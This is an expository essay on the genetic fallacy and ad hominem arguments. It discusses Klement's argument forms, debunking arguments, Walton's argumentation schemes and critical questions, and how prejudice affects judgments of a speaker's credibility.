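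A source can also produce mostly false beliefs just because the claims it produces are improbable. Suppose a man dreams of six numbers and believes that they will win next week's lottery. Beliefs formed this way are nearly always false, so the case fits Klement's form for anti-reliable processes, and the conclusion that the man is probably wrong is correct. But any other six numbers would have been just as unlikely to win, so the dream isn't evidence for or against his numbers. Klement's definition doesn't separate this case from the prisoner's. A critic who points to a source's terrible record should therefore check whether guesses about the same questions would have done any better.

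Critics sometimes try to discredit a belief by citing the class, race or gender of the people who hold it. Klement says this fails unless the beliefs those people form on the subject are mostly false. He mentions the philosopher Margaret Crouch's suggestion that some feminist authors might be arguing roughly that men often form beliefs in male-biased ways, and that these ways usually lead to falsehoods. Crouch thinks this argument has serious problems, but it contains the premise that such arguments need, and people can look for evidence about that premise.

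### Applying the forms to the politician

Suppose that after the study of her voters, Klement's politician adopted the view that stricter background checks would reduce shootings. A critic says she is wrong because she holds this view only to win votes.

None of the forms supports the critic's argument. She adopted the position because of voters' opinions, but those opinions don't make it false that background checks reduce shootings. The critic also hasn't shown that positions politicians adopt to win votes are mostly wrong, and some of them, such as opposition to drunk driving, are right.

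If a politician takes a position even though it costs her campaign contributions, her admirers can't conclude from that alone that the position is right. They would need evidence that the positions people make sacrifices for are mostly right, and people have made great sacrifices for terrible causes.

If her constituents had lived under several different gun laws and seen the results, their opinion would be some evidence about which laws work, and that evidence would also support a position she copied from them. This argument would have Klement's fifth form, and it would work even though her motive was purely electoral. Calling the original argument fallacious means only that the study and her ambition, by themselves, don't connect her position with what background checks do.

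### Arguing from the existence of a belief to its truth

People seldom know for certain where a belief came from, even one of their own, so they have to infer its origin by asking what would best explain why someone holds it. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed abduction as a separate kind of inference, sometimes described it as reasoning from effect to cause.

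Klement is most interested in arguments that start only from the fact that somebody holds a belief, and conclude that the belief is true because its truth is part of the best explanation of why they hold it. He calls this self-referential abduction. Writing in 2002, he imagines being asked where the 2004 Summer Olympics will take place. He is convinced it will be Athens, but he can't remember reading or hearing this anywhere. He could reassure himself as follows.

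1. He firmly believes that the 2004 Games will be in Athens.
2. He is very unlikely to have got such a belief from an eight-ball or by speculating about likely cities, so the best explanation is that he learned it from a reliable source, such as a newspaper.
3. Therefore, the Games will probably be in Athens.

The argument contains no information about the Olympics except his own belief. It still seems quite good, and most people rely on something like it whenever they trust a fact they can't remember learning.

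His other example is a mathematician who has finished a long proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether she can really have proved it. The proof consists of steps that anyone can check, so it is not genetic reasoning. But she may also reason that, since she is good at mathematics and doesn't often make mistakes, the best explanation of why the proof seems correct to her is that it is correct and she has recognised this. That is genetic reasoning, because it depends on how she came to believe that the proof works.

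Philosophers and ordinary believers sometimes reason in a similar way about much larger questions. Klement gives three examples, which he calls crude and does not endorse:

- Most people agree about which physical objects are around them, and the best explanation is that the objects exist and cause them to think so.
- People's moral intuitions are very similar, and the best explanation is that there are objective moral truths which people can somehow detect.
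- Whole communities have believed that the scriptures describe the life of a real person, and the best explanation is that Jesus lived and did roughly what the scriptures say.

He has often heard students argue like this about Christianity or the external world, and notes that Ronald Reagan reportedly gave a similar argument for Christian doctrine. He also thinks such reasoning matters a good deal to philosophy, because experiments and deductive proofs can't settle most philosophical questions.

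These arguments vary a lot in strength. In the Olympics case, the route from the facts to the belief is well known, since the organisers announce the host city, newspapers print it and people read them. The moral case has no route as definite. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths disagree about how anyone detects them, and "somehow" leaves out most of the explanation.

It also matters how much better the best explanation is than the others. If a belief has three possible explanations, and the best has a 40% chance of being correct while the other two have 30% each, the best explanation is probably wrong. Klement says in a note that on some accounts of abduction the best explanation need not be the correct one, which makes the critic's job easier.

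### Offering a better explanation

If an argument relies on a claim about what best explains a belief, a critic may reply that something else explains it better. This is Klement's eighth form. If someone argues for Christianity from the fact that so many people have accepted it for so long, a critic may answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform better explains its acceptance. If someone argues for a moral theory from her moral intuitions, a critic may answer that they come from her culture or social position.

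Klement's most useful point is probably that both replies look like textbook examples of the genetic fallacy when taken out of context. Whether "you only think that because of your upbringing" is a fallacy may depend on what the other person has just said. It is a poor answer to someone who has given evidence about a policy's effects, but a relevant one to someone who has offered her own conviction as evidence.

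If the reply works, it removes an argument for the belief without showing that the belief is false. A person who wishes for an afterlife and has conformist neighbours would believe in one for those reasons whether or not it existed. The critic has blocked the inference from "people believe it" to "it is true", but any other arguments for Christianity are unaffected. Klement doesn't claim that the critic is right about Christianity. He says that the best explanations of religious and moral beliefs are controversial, and that a critic who is mistaken about them has committed a factual error rather than a fallacy.

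A rival explanation sometimes only has to be equally good. Klement imagines a follower of the philosopher George Berkeley who says that God's orderly nature explains people's shared experiences at least as well as material objects do. If the two explanations are equally good, material objects are not the best explanation, and the argument for them fails.

However, Klement's form has a gap because it lets a critic reject the argument whenever the proposed explanation isn't the best one, whatever the better one is. Suppose the man who believes the Games will be in Athens never read about them in a newspaper, but heard about them from a friend on the Greek organising committee. The newspaper explanation is wrong, so the critic can reject the argument, but the better explanation gives the man more reason to trust his belief. The critic's reply undermines the argument only if, according to the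 rival explanation, people would have held the belief whether or not it was true.

A rival explanation also has to explain the same fact that the argument starts from. Pressure to conform may explain why a belief spread through a community and lasted for centuries, but it can't explain how the first people came to hold it, since nobody else held it yet. Conformity may therefore weaken an argument for historical Christianity that starts from how widespread the belief is. To answer an argument that starts from how the belief began, a critic needs a different explanation, such as that somebody invented or exaggerated the stories.

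The Olympics and proof examples can be described as ordinary induction from past cases rather than as inferences to the best explanation. The man may know that his firm beliefs about such things have nearly always turned out to be right, and expect the same this time. Klement accepts this description but argues that the reasoning would still be genetic, because a good record supports a prediction only if something connects being convinced with being right, and that can only be the way the man forms his beliefs.

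His example of a mathematician shows why this is plausible. Her proofs have usually been correct, which is a good reason to trust the new one. But suppose a colleague points out that she finished it under great stress, facing a deadline and pressure to publish. This is evidence about whether her usual record applies, so she can't dismiss it as gossip about her private life. The colleague hasn't found a mistake in the proof, though, and the mathematician may check it again and find none.

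### Whether the arguments are circular

Klement admits that the simplest of his arguments can be accused of begging the question, or assuming what it is supposed to prove. To show that the cat's being on the mat caused the belief that it is there, someone must first show that the cat is on the mat, and that makes an argument from the belief's origin unnecessary.

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, discuss a case from Korman and Locke that makes the difficulty clearer. Sonya is in a lit room and can't tell whether the light comes from overhead lamps or an open skylight. She sees a switch labelled "lights" in the "on" position and another labelled "skylight" in the "closed" position, so she concludes the lamps are on. Then she learns the switches control some other room.

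If the lamps in her room are on, they helped cause her belief, because she read the switches by their light. She could argue that the lamps must be on because their being on helped cause her belief. This argument is valid, and if the lamps are on, both its premises are true. But it doesn't help her tell whether they are on, because if the skylight is open, she read the switches by daylight and would have reached the same conclusion.

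Klement thinks arguments from the best explanation are stronger, because they start from the fact that people hold the belief, which nobody disputes. He doesn't think they avoid the problem entirely, since it may be hard to defend the explanation without assuming the conclusion. The test seems to be whether someone could establish that the source is reliable without first deciding whether the belief is true. This is easy in the Olympics example, because one can find out that newspapers are usually right about host cities without knowing where the next Games will be. It is much harder to establish that people can reliably detect moral truths, because checking this means deciding which moral claims are true.

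Korman and Locke are more tolerant of this kind of circularity. They imagine a woman who believes in a Creator of All Things and learns that her belief is a by-product of evolution. She reasons that the Creator is also responsible for evolution, so her belief is connected with the truth after all. They see nothing wrong with this, because forbidding her to rely on her belief at this point would assume what is in question, that the discovery has already discredited it.

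They may be right that the discovery alone doesn't oblige her to stop believing. But her reasoning gives someone who doubts that a Creator exists no reason to change his mind. An astrologer could reassure herself in much the same way, by reasoning that the stars led her to astrology. Such reasoning can at most keep a belief from losing support it already had.

### How finely to describe a process

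Several of Klement's argument forms need a premise about how often a process leads to true beliefs, so anyone using them has to decide what counts as the process. This is the generality problem, which McBrayer encountered with the mechanism for detecting agents. Klement mentions the problem and sets it aside, but it affects even his Olympics example.

Suppose the man did read about Athens in a newspaper. If his process is described as "believing what he reads", it includes novels, advertisements and encyclopedias, so its overall record is little help in judging this case. Describing it as "believing what this newspaper says about where the 2004 Summer Games will be" narrows it to a single belief. The process is then either always right or always wrong, and nobody can tell which without finding out whether the belief is true.

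Korman and Locke give an example in which describing a belief-forming process very narrowly leads to an absurd result. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician friend telling him that somebody had proved it. He later discovers that he actually heard this from a member of the Fermat Society, a group of Fermat's descendants who profit from the theorem's fame and so tell everyone that it has been proved, without knowing whether it has. Fred should stop relying on what he heard. But the theorem is true, as Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, and the society always says that it is. If Fred's process is "believing the Fermat Society about whether the theorem is true", it never produces a false belief.

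Other descriptions of Fred's method give different results. Korman and Locke ask whether the method is believing what people tell him, believing members of the society or believing people with ulterior motives. All three descriptions are accurate, but believing what people tell him is presumably much more reliable than believing people with ulterior motives. Ward doubts that paranoid schizophrenia is an anti-reliable source of beliefs, and he also leaves open whether anyone could single out the illness as one belief-forming process.

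A description is too narrow if working out the record requires knowing whether the disputed belief is true, as it does with the Fermat Society. It is too broad if it leaves out something that affects accuracy. The mathematician under pressure shouldn't use her record for all her proofs if she knows she makes more mistakes when she is in a hurry. But there is no point in counting only the proofs she finished on a Tuesday unless someone has a reason to think the day affects her accuracy.

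A critic should also decide how to describe a belief's origin before looking at which beliefs that description discredits. If he dismisses an opponent's view because it came from "a book by someone with political opinions", he should check how many of his own views came from such books.

### Beliefs with bad causes and good evidence

Few philosophers seem to have replied to Klement directly. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists works that cite him, but most are about genealogies and debunking arguments in general, and none of their abstracts objects to his argument forms. The objections that bear on his account come from a dispute over what connection a belief must have to the facts for the believer to go on holding it.

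Korman and Locke think that learning about a belief's origin undermines it when the believer is no longer entitled to think that there is a suitable explanatory connection between the belief and the truth. Sonny's belief about tomorrow's sunrise shows that the fact itself doesn't have to explain the belief. They consider three weaker requirements:

- A fact about the same subject explains the belief, as past sunrises explain Sonny's.
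- Something that explains the belief also explains the fact.
- The facts that explain the belief support it.

They defend a refined version of the last, which is close to the idea behind Klement's fifth form.

Bourget and Mendelovici argue that no requirement of this sort can be right, because a belief can have a cause unconnected with its subject and still have excellent evidence. In their example, a random cosmic event causes a child, Gabby, to believe that ripe Gala apples are red before she has seen or heard of one. The event also fixes the belief, so that no experience or reasoning can strengthen or weaken it. She grows up, sees many ripe Gala apples that are red, and then learns about the cosmic event. Nothing that explains her belief is connected with apples, yet Bourget and Mendelovici think that it is still justified because of what she has seen.

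This is debatable. Gabby would still have believed the apples were red if they had all been green, which seems a serious defect in how she holds the belief. On Egeland's distinction, she has good grounds for the belief but doesn't hold it because of them. Still, it would be absurd to tell her that she has no good reason to think Gala apples are red.

The example is a problem for critics who treat a bad cause as enough to discredit a belief, but it does not threaten Klement's forms. The cosmic event was random with respect to apples, so by his account it neither supports the belief nor counts against it. His counterargument applies only to someone who offers the belief's origin as evidence, and Gabby would point to the apples instead.

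Bourget and Mendelovici propose examining the evidence for a belief instead of its cause. They say that a person's evidence for a belief stops supporting it when she learns that she was no more likely to have that evidence if the belief is true than if it is false. In their example, Carlos thinks that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, and then finds out that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A even if he were a bad student, so the grade is not evidence that he is a good one.

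This test also explains why pointing to wishful thinking or conformity is such an effective answer to an argument that treats people's belief in something as evidence that it is true. If they would have been just as likely to believe it had it been false, their belief is no better as evidence than an A from Alice.

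## Testing whether the case rests on the speaker's credibility

A speaker's word, like Bob's grade, supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. The speaker's honesty, knowledge and interests therefore all matter. But a listener who can check the speaker's reasons may not need her word, just as Carlos can judge Bob's work without the grade if he has read Bob's essays.

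The third step is therefore to work out how much of a case depends on trusting the speaker. A good way is to imagine that the case arrived in an unsigned letter. A proof that there is no largest prime number would be just as convincing, but a report that a man left a building at ten o'clock would be weak evidence, because the reader couldn't tell who had seen him, or whether anyone had. Most cases fall in between. A letter urging a town to close a bridge might contain a calculation that any engineer could repeat and a measurement of the cracks that only the writer had made.

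According to Peach's *Piggybacking In?* (2020), the philosopher Audrey Yap thinks that people who commit an ad hominem fallacy wrongly treat an argument as testimony. On this view, it is a fallacy to dismiss the bridge calculation because the writer is a known liar, but not to want the cracks measured again.

A speaker's identity can matter even when listeners can check every premise. A salesman may give five true facts about a car and leave out a sixth, and checking the five won't reveal the sixth. His commission is a reason to look for what he has left out, but not to doubt the five facts.

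### Personal attacks as defeasible arguments

In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the logician Douglas Walton (2010) treats personal attacks as defeasible arguments that are sometimes reasonable. He describes them with argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of defeasible argument, each with critical questions for testing arguments that fit it. Godden and Walton (2007) describe the usual view, on which an argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion and puts the burden of proof on whoever objects. On this view, asking a critical question defeats the presumption.

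The schemes rely on generalisations that allow exceptions. Walton explains these by comparing three statements about birds. "All birds fly" is false if a single bird can't. "98.6 per cent of birds fly" is a statistic. "Birds fly", in its ordinary sense, means that we can expect a bird to fly unless it is unusual in some way, and nobody could list all those ways in advance. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, people can still say that birds fly, but they can't conclude from this that Tweety does. Ward showed that a critic's universal premise about bad causes nearly always fails because of a single counterexample. A premise like "birds fly" can still hold despite counterexamples, but it supports only a provisional conclusion.

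The direct ad hominem argument attacks the speaker's character. With its generalisation written in, it goes like this:

1. The speaker is a person of bad character.
2. Generally, though with exceptions, people should not accept the arguments of a person of bad character.
3. Therefore, unless this case is an exception, people should not accept the speaker's argument.

It has three critical questions:

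- How good is the evidence for the charge against the speaker's character?
- Does character matter in the kind of discussion that is going on?
- Is the conclusion that people should reject the speaker's claim altogether, whatever other evidence there is for it, or only that her support for it should count for less?

Logic textbooks usually call this argument "abusive", but Walton finds the label misleading. Lawyers reasonably attack witnesses' credibility in cross-examination, because a court that hears testimony has to assume that the witness is honest.

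The generalisation is hard to believe without the critical questions. Euclid's proofs would be just as good if he had been a thief, and the same is true of any argument that people can check for themselves. The scheme is plausible only for arguments that depend on the speaker's honesty, so whether it applies depends mostly on the critical question about whether character matters.

The circumstantial ad hominem argument accuses the speaker of not practising what she preaches:

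1. The speaker argues for some conclusion.
2. Her actions or circumstances show that she is committed to the opposite.
3. This casts doubt on whether she sincerely believes her own argument.
4. Therefore, her argument is less plausible, or not plausible at all.

Walton gives it four critical questions:

- Does the evidence show a real conflict between what she says and what she does?
- Could she explain the conflict away, or show that it doesn't make her less credible?
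- Does her argument depend on her credibility?
- Is the conclusion only that her credibility is in question, or that what she argued for is false?

On this account, pointing out an inconsistency is an ad hominem argument only when the critic uses the inconsistency to attack the speaker's sincerity.

A dispute over the Canadian seal hunt shows how the questions work. Rocco DiSpirito, a New York chef, called the hunt inhumane and supported a boycott of Canadian snow crab to put pressure on the sealers. The sealers called him a hypocrite because he served foie gras, which comes from force-fed geese. The conflict seems real, since someone who objects to cruelty to seals ought to object to cruelty to geese. But whether clubbing seals is inhumane doesn't depend on the chef's credibility, because people can find out how seals die without asking him. A vice-president of the Humane Society, which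 was running the campaign, answered that the group opposed foie gras too, but that the issue was seals.

Sometimes a speaker's conduct conflicts with their argument less than their opponent thinks. In an old example, someone accuses a hunter of barbarity for killing animals for sport, and the hunter asks why the accuser eats beef. The logician Augustus De Morgan replied in 1847 that the cases would be parallel only if the accuser became a butcher for amusement.

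A list of critical questions doesn't settle who must produce the evidence when someone asks one. Walton addresses this with Carneades, a computer model of argument that separates assumptions from exceptions. The attacker must defend an assumption as soon as anyone challenges it, while an exception blocks the argument only once there is evidence for it. For the direct attack, the assumptions include that there is evidence for the charge and that character is at issue. Asking the attacker for evidence is therefore enough, and the speaker doesn't have to prove her good character first. This matters because, as Walton remarks, many such attacks rest on innuendo.

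### Lowering credibility and rejecting the conclusion

The most important critical question is whether the critic wants to lower the speaker's credibility or to reject what she says. In Walton's standard example, a parent tells her child that smoking causes disease and that he shouldn't smoke. The child replies that she smokes herself, and adds "So much for your argument". If he means that the argument is worthless, he is probably committing a fallacy. She might be able to show him pictures of diseased lungs, and that evidence doesn't depend on whether she smokes. If he means only that he doubts her sincerity, he has a point. But she may be able to answer that she has tried hard to stop and that nicotine is addictive, which is another reason for him not to start.

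Suppose three people ring the fire brigade about smoke from the same warehouse, and one of them is a notorious hoaxer. The dispatcher can ignore the hoaxer and still have two good reports. If the hoaxer were the only caller, she would have no report to rely on, but his record would not be evidence that there was no fire. How far his record should lower the value of his report depends on how often he would ring when there was no fire.

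The wording of the circumstantial scheme slightly obscures this. The scheme's conclusion is that the speaker's argument has become less plausible, which a reader may take to mean that the claim she argued for is now less likely than it was before anyone argued for it. The critic can justifiably claim only that the speaker's sincerity no longer helps her argument.

### Wilma and the coal company

In a bias ad hominem argument, a critic cites the speaker's interests or affiliations as a reason to doubt her impartiality. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss a case in which Wilma tells Bob that reports greatly exaggerate the problem of acid rain and that doing something about it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of an American coal company and says that nobody should take her argument at face value.

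The child objects that the parent's conduct conflicts with her advice, whereas Bob objects that Wilma's opinion fits her interests suspiciously well. Bob does not have to say that Wilma has a bad character, because even an honest person with money in coal may find it hard to be fair about acid rain.

Krabbe and Walton's description of this type of argument fits the same pattern as the other schemes:

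1. The speaker has something to gain from a claim, or a loyalty that commits her to it.
2. Generally, though with exceptions, people in that position weigh the evidence less fairly.
3. Therefore, unless this case is an exception, listeners should not take her argument at face value.

The critical questions also apply here, with small changes. Bob needs evidence that Wilma has the interest, and her seat on the board provides it. The interest must also be relevant to what she said, and it is, because coal-burning power stations are a major cause of acid rain and her company would lose money if the government restricted them.

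It is less clear whether the director's argument depends on her credibility, because she makes two claims. She says that the reports exaggerate because they counted some lakes twice. Bob can check this in the reports, and her directorship doesn't affect what he will find. She also says that cleaner chimneys would bankrupt the industry, but her figures come from company accounts that Bob has never seen, so he has to rely on her word for them.

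Wilma's job also gives her knowledge. Walton has another scheme, the argument from position to know, in which a listener accepts a claim as true because it comes from a source in a position to know about the subject. One of its critical questions is whether the source is honest. Wilma probably knows more than Bob about what cleaner chimneys cost, but she also has more reason to overstate it, so Bob would do best to ask her for the accounts.

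Krabbe and Walton think Bob's argument is good and contributes usefully to the discussion. They add that people easily overrate such arguments by treating them as the last word. Their verdict depends on Wilma having kept quiet about the directorship. If she had mentioned it at the start, the others could have allowed for it, and Bob would have told them nothing new.

### The Houtlosser dilemma

Peter Houtlosser, who heard Walton lecture on this case in 1991, noticed that critics can attack Wilma whichever side she takes. If she says acid rain is a minor problem, they can accuse her of bias, and if she says it is a serious one, they can ask why she works for a company that causes it. AI executives who talk about the dangers of AI are in much the same position.

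Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser dilemma. It seems to imply that nobody should join the board of a coal company, or that directors who do should never discuss acid rain. But it would be strange if the people who know an industry best could never say anything about it.

They solve this by treating both attacks as reasonable but defeasible. Each attack puts a burden on Wilma, and the others must let her try to meet it. If she thinks acid rain is serious, she can admit that her company adds to the problem and explain that she and other directors are trying to change that. If she thinks it isn't, she can admit that people would expect a coal director to say so, and then point out that an independent agency recently investigated and reached the same conclusion.

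Wilma's reply about the agency is good because Bob can read the agency's report himself, so it no longer matters whether anyone trusts her. He may want to know who paid for the report and whether she left out others that disagree with it, but these are questions about evidence. Her other reply explains her conduct, and she needs it only if someone takes her job as a sign that she is insincere.

The two sides of the dilemma may not be equally bad for her. Saying that acid rain is serious could cost her company money, and people usually give more credit to an admission than to an excuse. The charge of hypocrisy may embarrass her, but it gives little reason to think she is wrong about acid rain.

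### When a charge of bias poisons the well

Poisoning the well is an attack on a speaker meant to discredit in advance anything she may say. Walton's *Poisoning the Well* (2006) describes it as a tactic for silencing an opponent, which violates her right to argue about something both sides have agreed to discuss.

Krabbe and Walton show the difference with a politician who says in a panel debate that force may be necessary to carry out the United Nations resolutions on Kuwait. A journalist on the panel might reply that he is only following the party line, that his view will win him votes, or that he has just bought many shares in an arms company. The charge about the shares is the most damaging, but he can answer any of these. He could name an issue on which he voted against his party, or produce an opinion poll in which his view was unpopular. The journalist could also say that, as a member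 of his party, he can never assess the matter objectively. This poisons the well, because the same charge applies to any reply he makes.

The claim that party members can never be objective is a stronger generalisation than the claim that they tend to favour the party's view. The weaker claim, like "birds fly", allows for exceptions such as an independent-minded member. The stronger one is like "all birds fly", and a single member who has judged fairly against his party's interest would refute it. An accuser who moves from the weaker claim to the stronger one needs much better evidence, and usually offers none.

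One can test whether an accuser has poisoned the well by asking what the speaker could say or produce that he would take seriously. If Bob answers "an independent study", he is still engaging with Wilma's case about acid rain, but not if he says that nothing from a coal director could ever change his mind. He can refuse to rely on her unsupported word about coal as long as he is still willing to look at her evidence. Police can likewise distrust a habitual liar and still watch the video she gives them.

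According to Krabbe and Walton, poisoning the well is always fallacious in a critical discussion, meaning one that aims to settle a difference of opinion by argument. If it is ever reasonable, it is for some other purpose. For example, a busy reader may stop reading an author who has misled her several times, but she is only deciding how to spend her time and hasn't found anything wrong with his next book.

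They are nearly as strict about the objection that someone is in no position to speak. In one of their examples, set in December 1990, a retired Dutch major general tells his family that the Netherlands should send ground forces to the Gulf, and his grandson replies that this is easy for him to say because he won't have to go. They take a more serious example from a 1986 interview in which Margaret Thatcher scorned people with good jobs and inflation-proof pensions who called for sanctions against South Africa. Steven Lukes objected that her principle would stop most people from taking a moral stand on many issues, including some on which politicians have a duty to take one. He also pointed to strong evidence that black South Africans, who stood to suffer from the sanctions, widely supported them.

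Krabbe and Walton put a third case in the same class. A grandson argues that a distant country's racist government should go, and his grandfather refuses to listen because the boy has never been there. Krabbe and Walton seem too hard on the grandfather. If the boy is describing daily life there, it matters whether he has seen it, and the scheme for the argument from position to know includes a question about that. If he is quoting the country's race laws, it doesn't matter where he has been, because anyone can read them.

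### How the type of discussion changes what is relevant

Whether a personal attack is relevant depends partly on the purpose of the conversation. Macagno (2008), in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, lists the six types of dialogue that Walton distinguishes: persuasion, inquiry, negotiation, information-seeking, deliberation and quarrelling. Each has its own aim, and a remark is relevant if it helps achieve that aim. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains several fallacies, including the ad hominem, as shifts from one type of dialogue to another. For example, a discussion of acid rain may turn into a quarrel about a person, which teaches the participants nothing more about acid rain.

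In a persuasion dialogue, participants who disagree try to settle the question by argument. Wilma's directorship is relevant here to any premise the others have to take on her word, but not to the rest of her case.

In a negotiation, the participants have conflicting interests and look for a settlement acceptable to both. If Wilma is negotiating emission limits with a regulator, everyone knows that she represents a coal company, so calling her biased would be pointless. The regulator would have more reason to ask whether her company kept its last agreement. Macagno makes a similar point about an anti-smoking campaigner who smokes. The objection "You do not practice what you preach" may be very effective when she is trying to persuade a smoker, but much less so when she is negotiating with a tobacco company.

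People who consult an expert are seeking information, and they depend heavily on the speaker. In one of Macagno's examples, the defence in a criminal trial calls a psychiatrist who has examined the complainant. He is ready to testify that she has a psychosis that causes sexual delusions she can't tell from real events. The jurors can't examine her, and most of them couldn't interpret the results if they did, so they have good reason to ask about his training, his record and who is paying him. The lawyers then use his opinion as a premise in their arguments, and the jurors can judge the reasoning from that premise without knowing anything about the psychiatrist.

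Macagno disagrees with Krabbe and Walton about Wilma. He calls Bob's attack fallacious in a persuasion dialogue because it presents her as someone who only wants to win and protect her interests, which makes it impossible to continue the discussion. Krabbe and Walton's reading is closer to what Bob said, which was only that nobody should take Wilma's argument at face value. People can do that and still continue the discussion. Macagno would be right if Bob had said that she couldn't be serious about anything.

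The type of dialogue also helps to explain when bias is objectionable. Walton's *Fundamentals of Critical Argumentation* distinguishes normal from troublesome bias. It is normal to have a point of view and to argue for it. A defence lawyer who presents only her client's case is doing her job, since another lawyer presents the case against him. As Macagno explains Walton's view, an advocate can argue for one side and still be willing to consider the evidence on both, but a biased person argues from his interests and isn't willing to weigh the other side fairly. News reports are a typical source of trouble, because a reader who thinks she is getting information may be getting one party's attempt to persuade her, with the other party's view left out.

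Wilma's bias would be fairly normal if she said she was a coal director and then argued against new limits. It becomes a problem if she lets people think she has no stake, or if she keeps repeating her cost figures after someone has shown her they are wrong. Bob can discover an undisclosed stake by finding her name on the company's website, but he has to listen to how she argues to learn whether she ignores corrections.

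### Hitchcock's case against the ad hominem fallacy

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock goes further than Walton in defending personal attacks. He takes a fallacy to be a mistake in reasoning that people often make and that often deceives. By this definition, a type of argument that is sometimes legitimate is not a fallacy, and neither is a remark that isn't reasoning at all, however rude it may be.

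He points out that the term *argumentum ad hominem* used to mean a respectable kind of argument, one from premises that the opponent had already accepted. John Locke used it this way in 1689. Richard Whately seems to have been the first to connect the term with a fallacy, in 1826, and he meant only the mistake of treating such an argument as a proof for everyone. The textbook fallacy of personal attack came later.

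Hitchcock then looks at actual personal attacks, some of which are merely diversions. In 1970 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, said that a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic to reach Biafra. A member of parliament who had bought the plane for the government said it could make the trip with proper stops. Trudeau suggested that it might not need to stop if the member went along and breathed into the tank. This was an insult about the man's drinking, and clearly not an argument about the plane's range.

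Hitchcock thinks charges of bias are usually warnings. After an executive of the Fur Council of Canada attacked Brigitte Bardot for opposing the seal hunt, a newspaper reader wrote sarcastically that the executive couldn't possibly be thinking of the fur industry's profits. The reader opposed the hunt on other grounds and didn't claim that the executive's interest proved the hunt wrong.

Hitchcock also questioned a scientist who had told an audience, on a slide, that people with much to lose from a change in policy backed nearly all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist said that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested by email that such remarks are usually a warning to examine an argument very carefully, and the scientist enthusiastically agreed that he had meant this.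 He added that he had told the audience to note an author's affiliation as well as the quality of the citations.

Much of Hitchcock's disagreement with Walton is about the word "fallacy". Krabbe and Walton use "ad hominem" for reasonable arguments as well as bad ones, and point out that the Latin name means an argument, not a fallacy. Walton would call a bad ad hominem a fallacy because it misuses a scheme that has proper uses, while Hitchcock thinks those proper uses are a reason not to call it one. But Hitchcock agrees that it would be a mistake to treat bias as proof that a position is wrong, so he and Walton would probably judge most actual arguments the same way.

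They disagree more about how often people make this mistake. Hitchcock examined real examples, a considerable advantage over textbooks that invent them. But his reading of the climate slide may be generous. By his own account, the scientist told the audience to look at citations as well as affiliations, but his first answer was about the critics' motives, and some listeners may have left thinking the criticisms were false. To answer Walton's question, the scientist would have had to say whether he meant to lower the critics' credibility or to reject their claims.

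### Lumer's criticism of the schemes

Christoph Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, thinks that the purpose of argument is to reach justified beliefs and pass them on, and that Walton's schemes serve this purpose poorly. The standard collection, which Walton wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, contains 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer (2016) had admired this material's richness and closeness to real arguments but found serious conceptual weaknesses in it.

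Lumer objects partly to Walton's method. Walton collected the kinds of argument that people often use, sorted the good from the bad and put the good ones into a standard form. Lumer would start from the purpose of an argument and work out which arguments serve it. The popularity of a pattern is weak evidence of its quality, since people argued from the positions of the stars for centuries.

Lumer also notes that most of the schemes leave out a premise, even where adding it would make the argument conclusive, and that Walton makes an argument's success depend on what an opponent says. Taken literally, Walton's standard would mean that a bad charge of bias could succeed because nobody questioned it.

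Walton's side can partly answer each of these points. His 2010 version of the ad hominem schemes supplies the missing premise and adds another, that nothing exceptional about the case has come to light so far. A reader can ask the critical questions without an opponent, as Lumer himself says, so an argument that nobody has questioned is merely untested.

The complaint about justification is harder to answer. The bias argument needs the premise that people with a certain interest generally weigh the evidence less fairly. The form of the argument doesn't show whether this is true. It may be true of salesmen talking about used cars but false of surgeons talking about anatomy. Walton's questions make the premise explicit, but testing it still requires evidence about salesmen and surgeons. The schemes are best used as a checklist, and people who use them that way can agree with much of what Lumer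 says.

### Speakers who start with less credibility

Peach argues that the schemes presume some basic social equality between the people arguing. Her main example is the scheme for the argument from position to know, in which a critic may ask whether the source is honest. Prejudice can affect the answer. Trudy Govier observed that people usually accept what others say about their own experience unless there is clear evidence against it. A listener who habitually distrusts women or black people will think he has such evidence whenever one of them speaks. Peach also mentions Miranda Fricker's example of a police officer who doesn't believe a man because he is black.

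The same thing can happen to experts. Peach reports Khameiel Al Tamini's point that a woman scientist may have less authority with an audience than an equally qualified man. The audience may ask the critical questions about expertise and reliability and rate her lower on both, without noticing why.

Prejudice can also make a fallacious attack more harmful. In an example Yap takes from the logicians John Woods and Walton, a man and a woman trade insults. She belittles his intelligence, and he calls her a "hysterical shrew". Both insults are irrelevant, but only his draws on a stereotype that will also count against her in other arguments. Yap adds that such an attack may lower a speaker's standing even with listeners who recognise it as a fallacy.

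A defender of Walton can reply that the questions, answered honestly, count against the police officer. He has no evidence that the man is dishonest, since being black isn't evidence of that, and an attack without evidence fails at the first question. The schemes didn't create his prejudice, and he would be no fairer without them. Any method that relies on testimony needs somebody to judge credibility, and that person may be prejudiced.

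This reply shows that the officer has misused the questions, but it doesn't help him notice his mistake. He might do better if he also asked whether he would have doubted the same story from a white man with the same record and the same interest in the outcome. Bob could ask himself a similar question about Wilma. If he readily accepts figures from a director of a wind-power company, her connection to the coal company isn't his real reason for doubting her figures.

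Krabbe and Walton's solution to the Houtlosser dilemma also works better for some speakers than for others. Wilma can meet her burden because independent agencies study acid rain, and her company could pay for a study if they didn't. A patient who tells her doctor about a pain that doesn't show up on any scan has only her word to offer. If the doctor wrongly decides that she is exaggerating, she can't refer him to an independent report, so he should have good evidence before he accuses her of it.

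## Estimating how much a suspect source should change a belief

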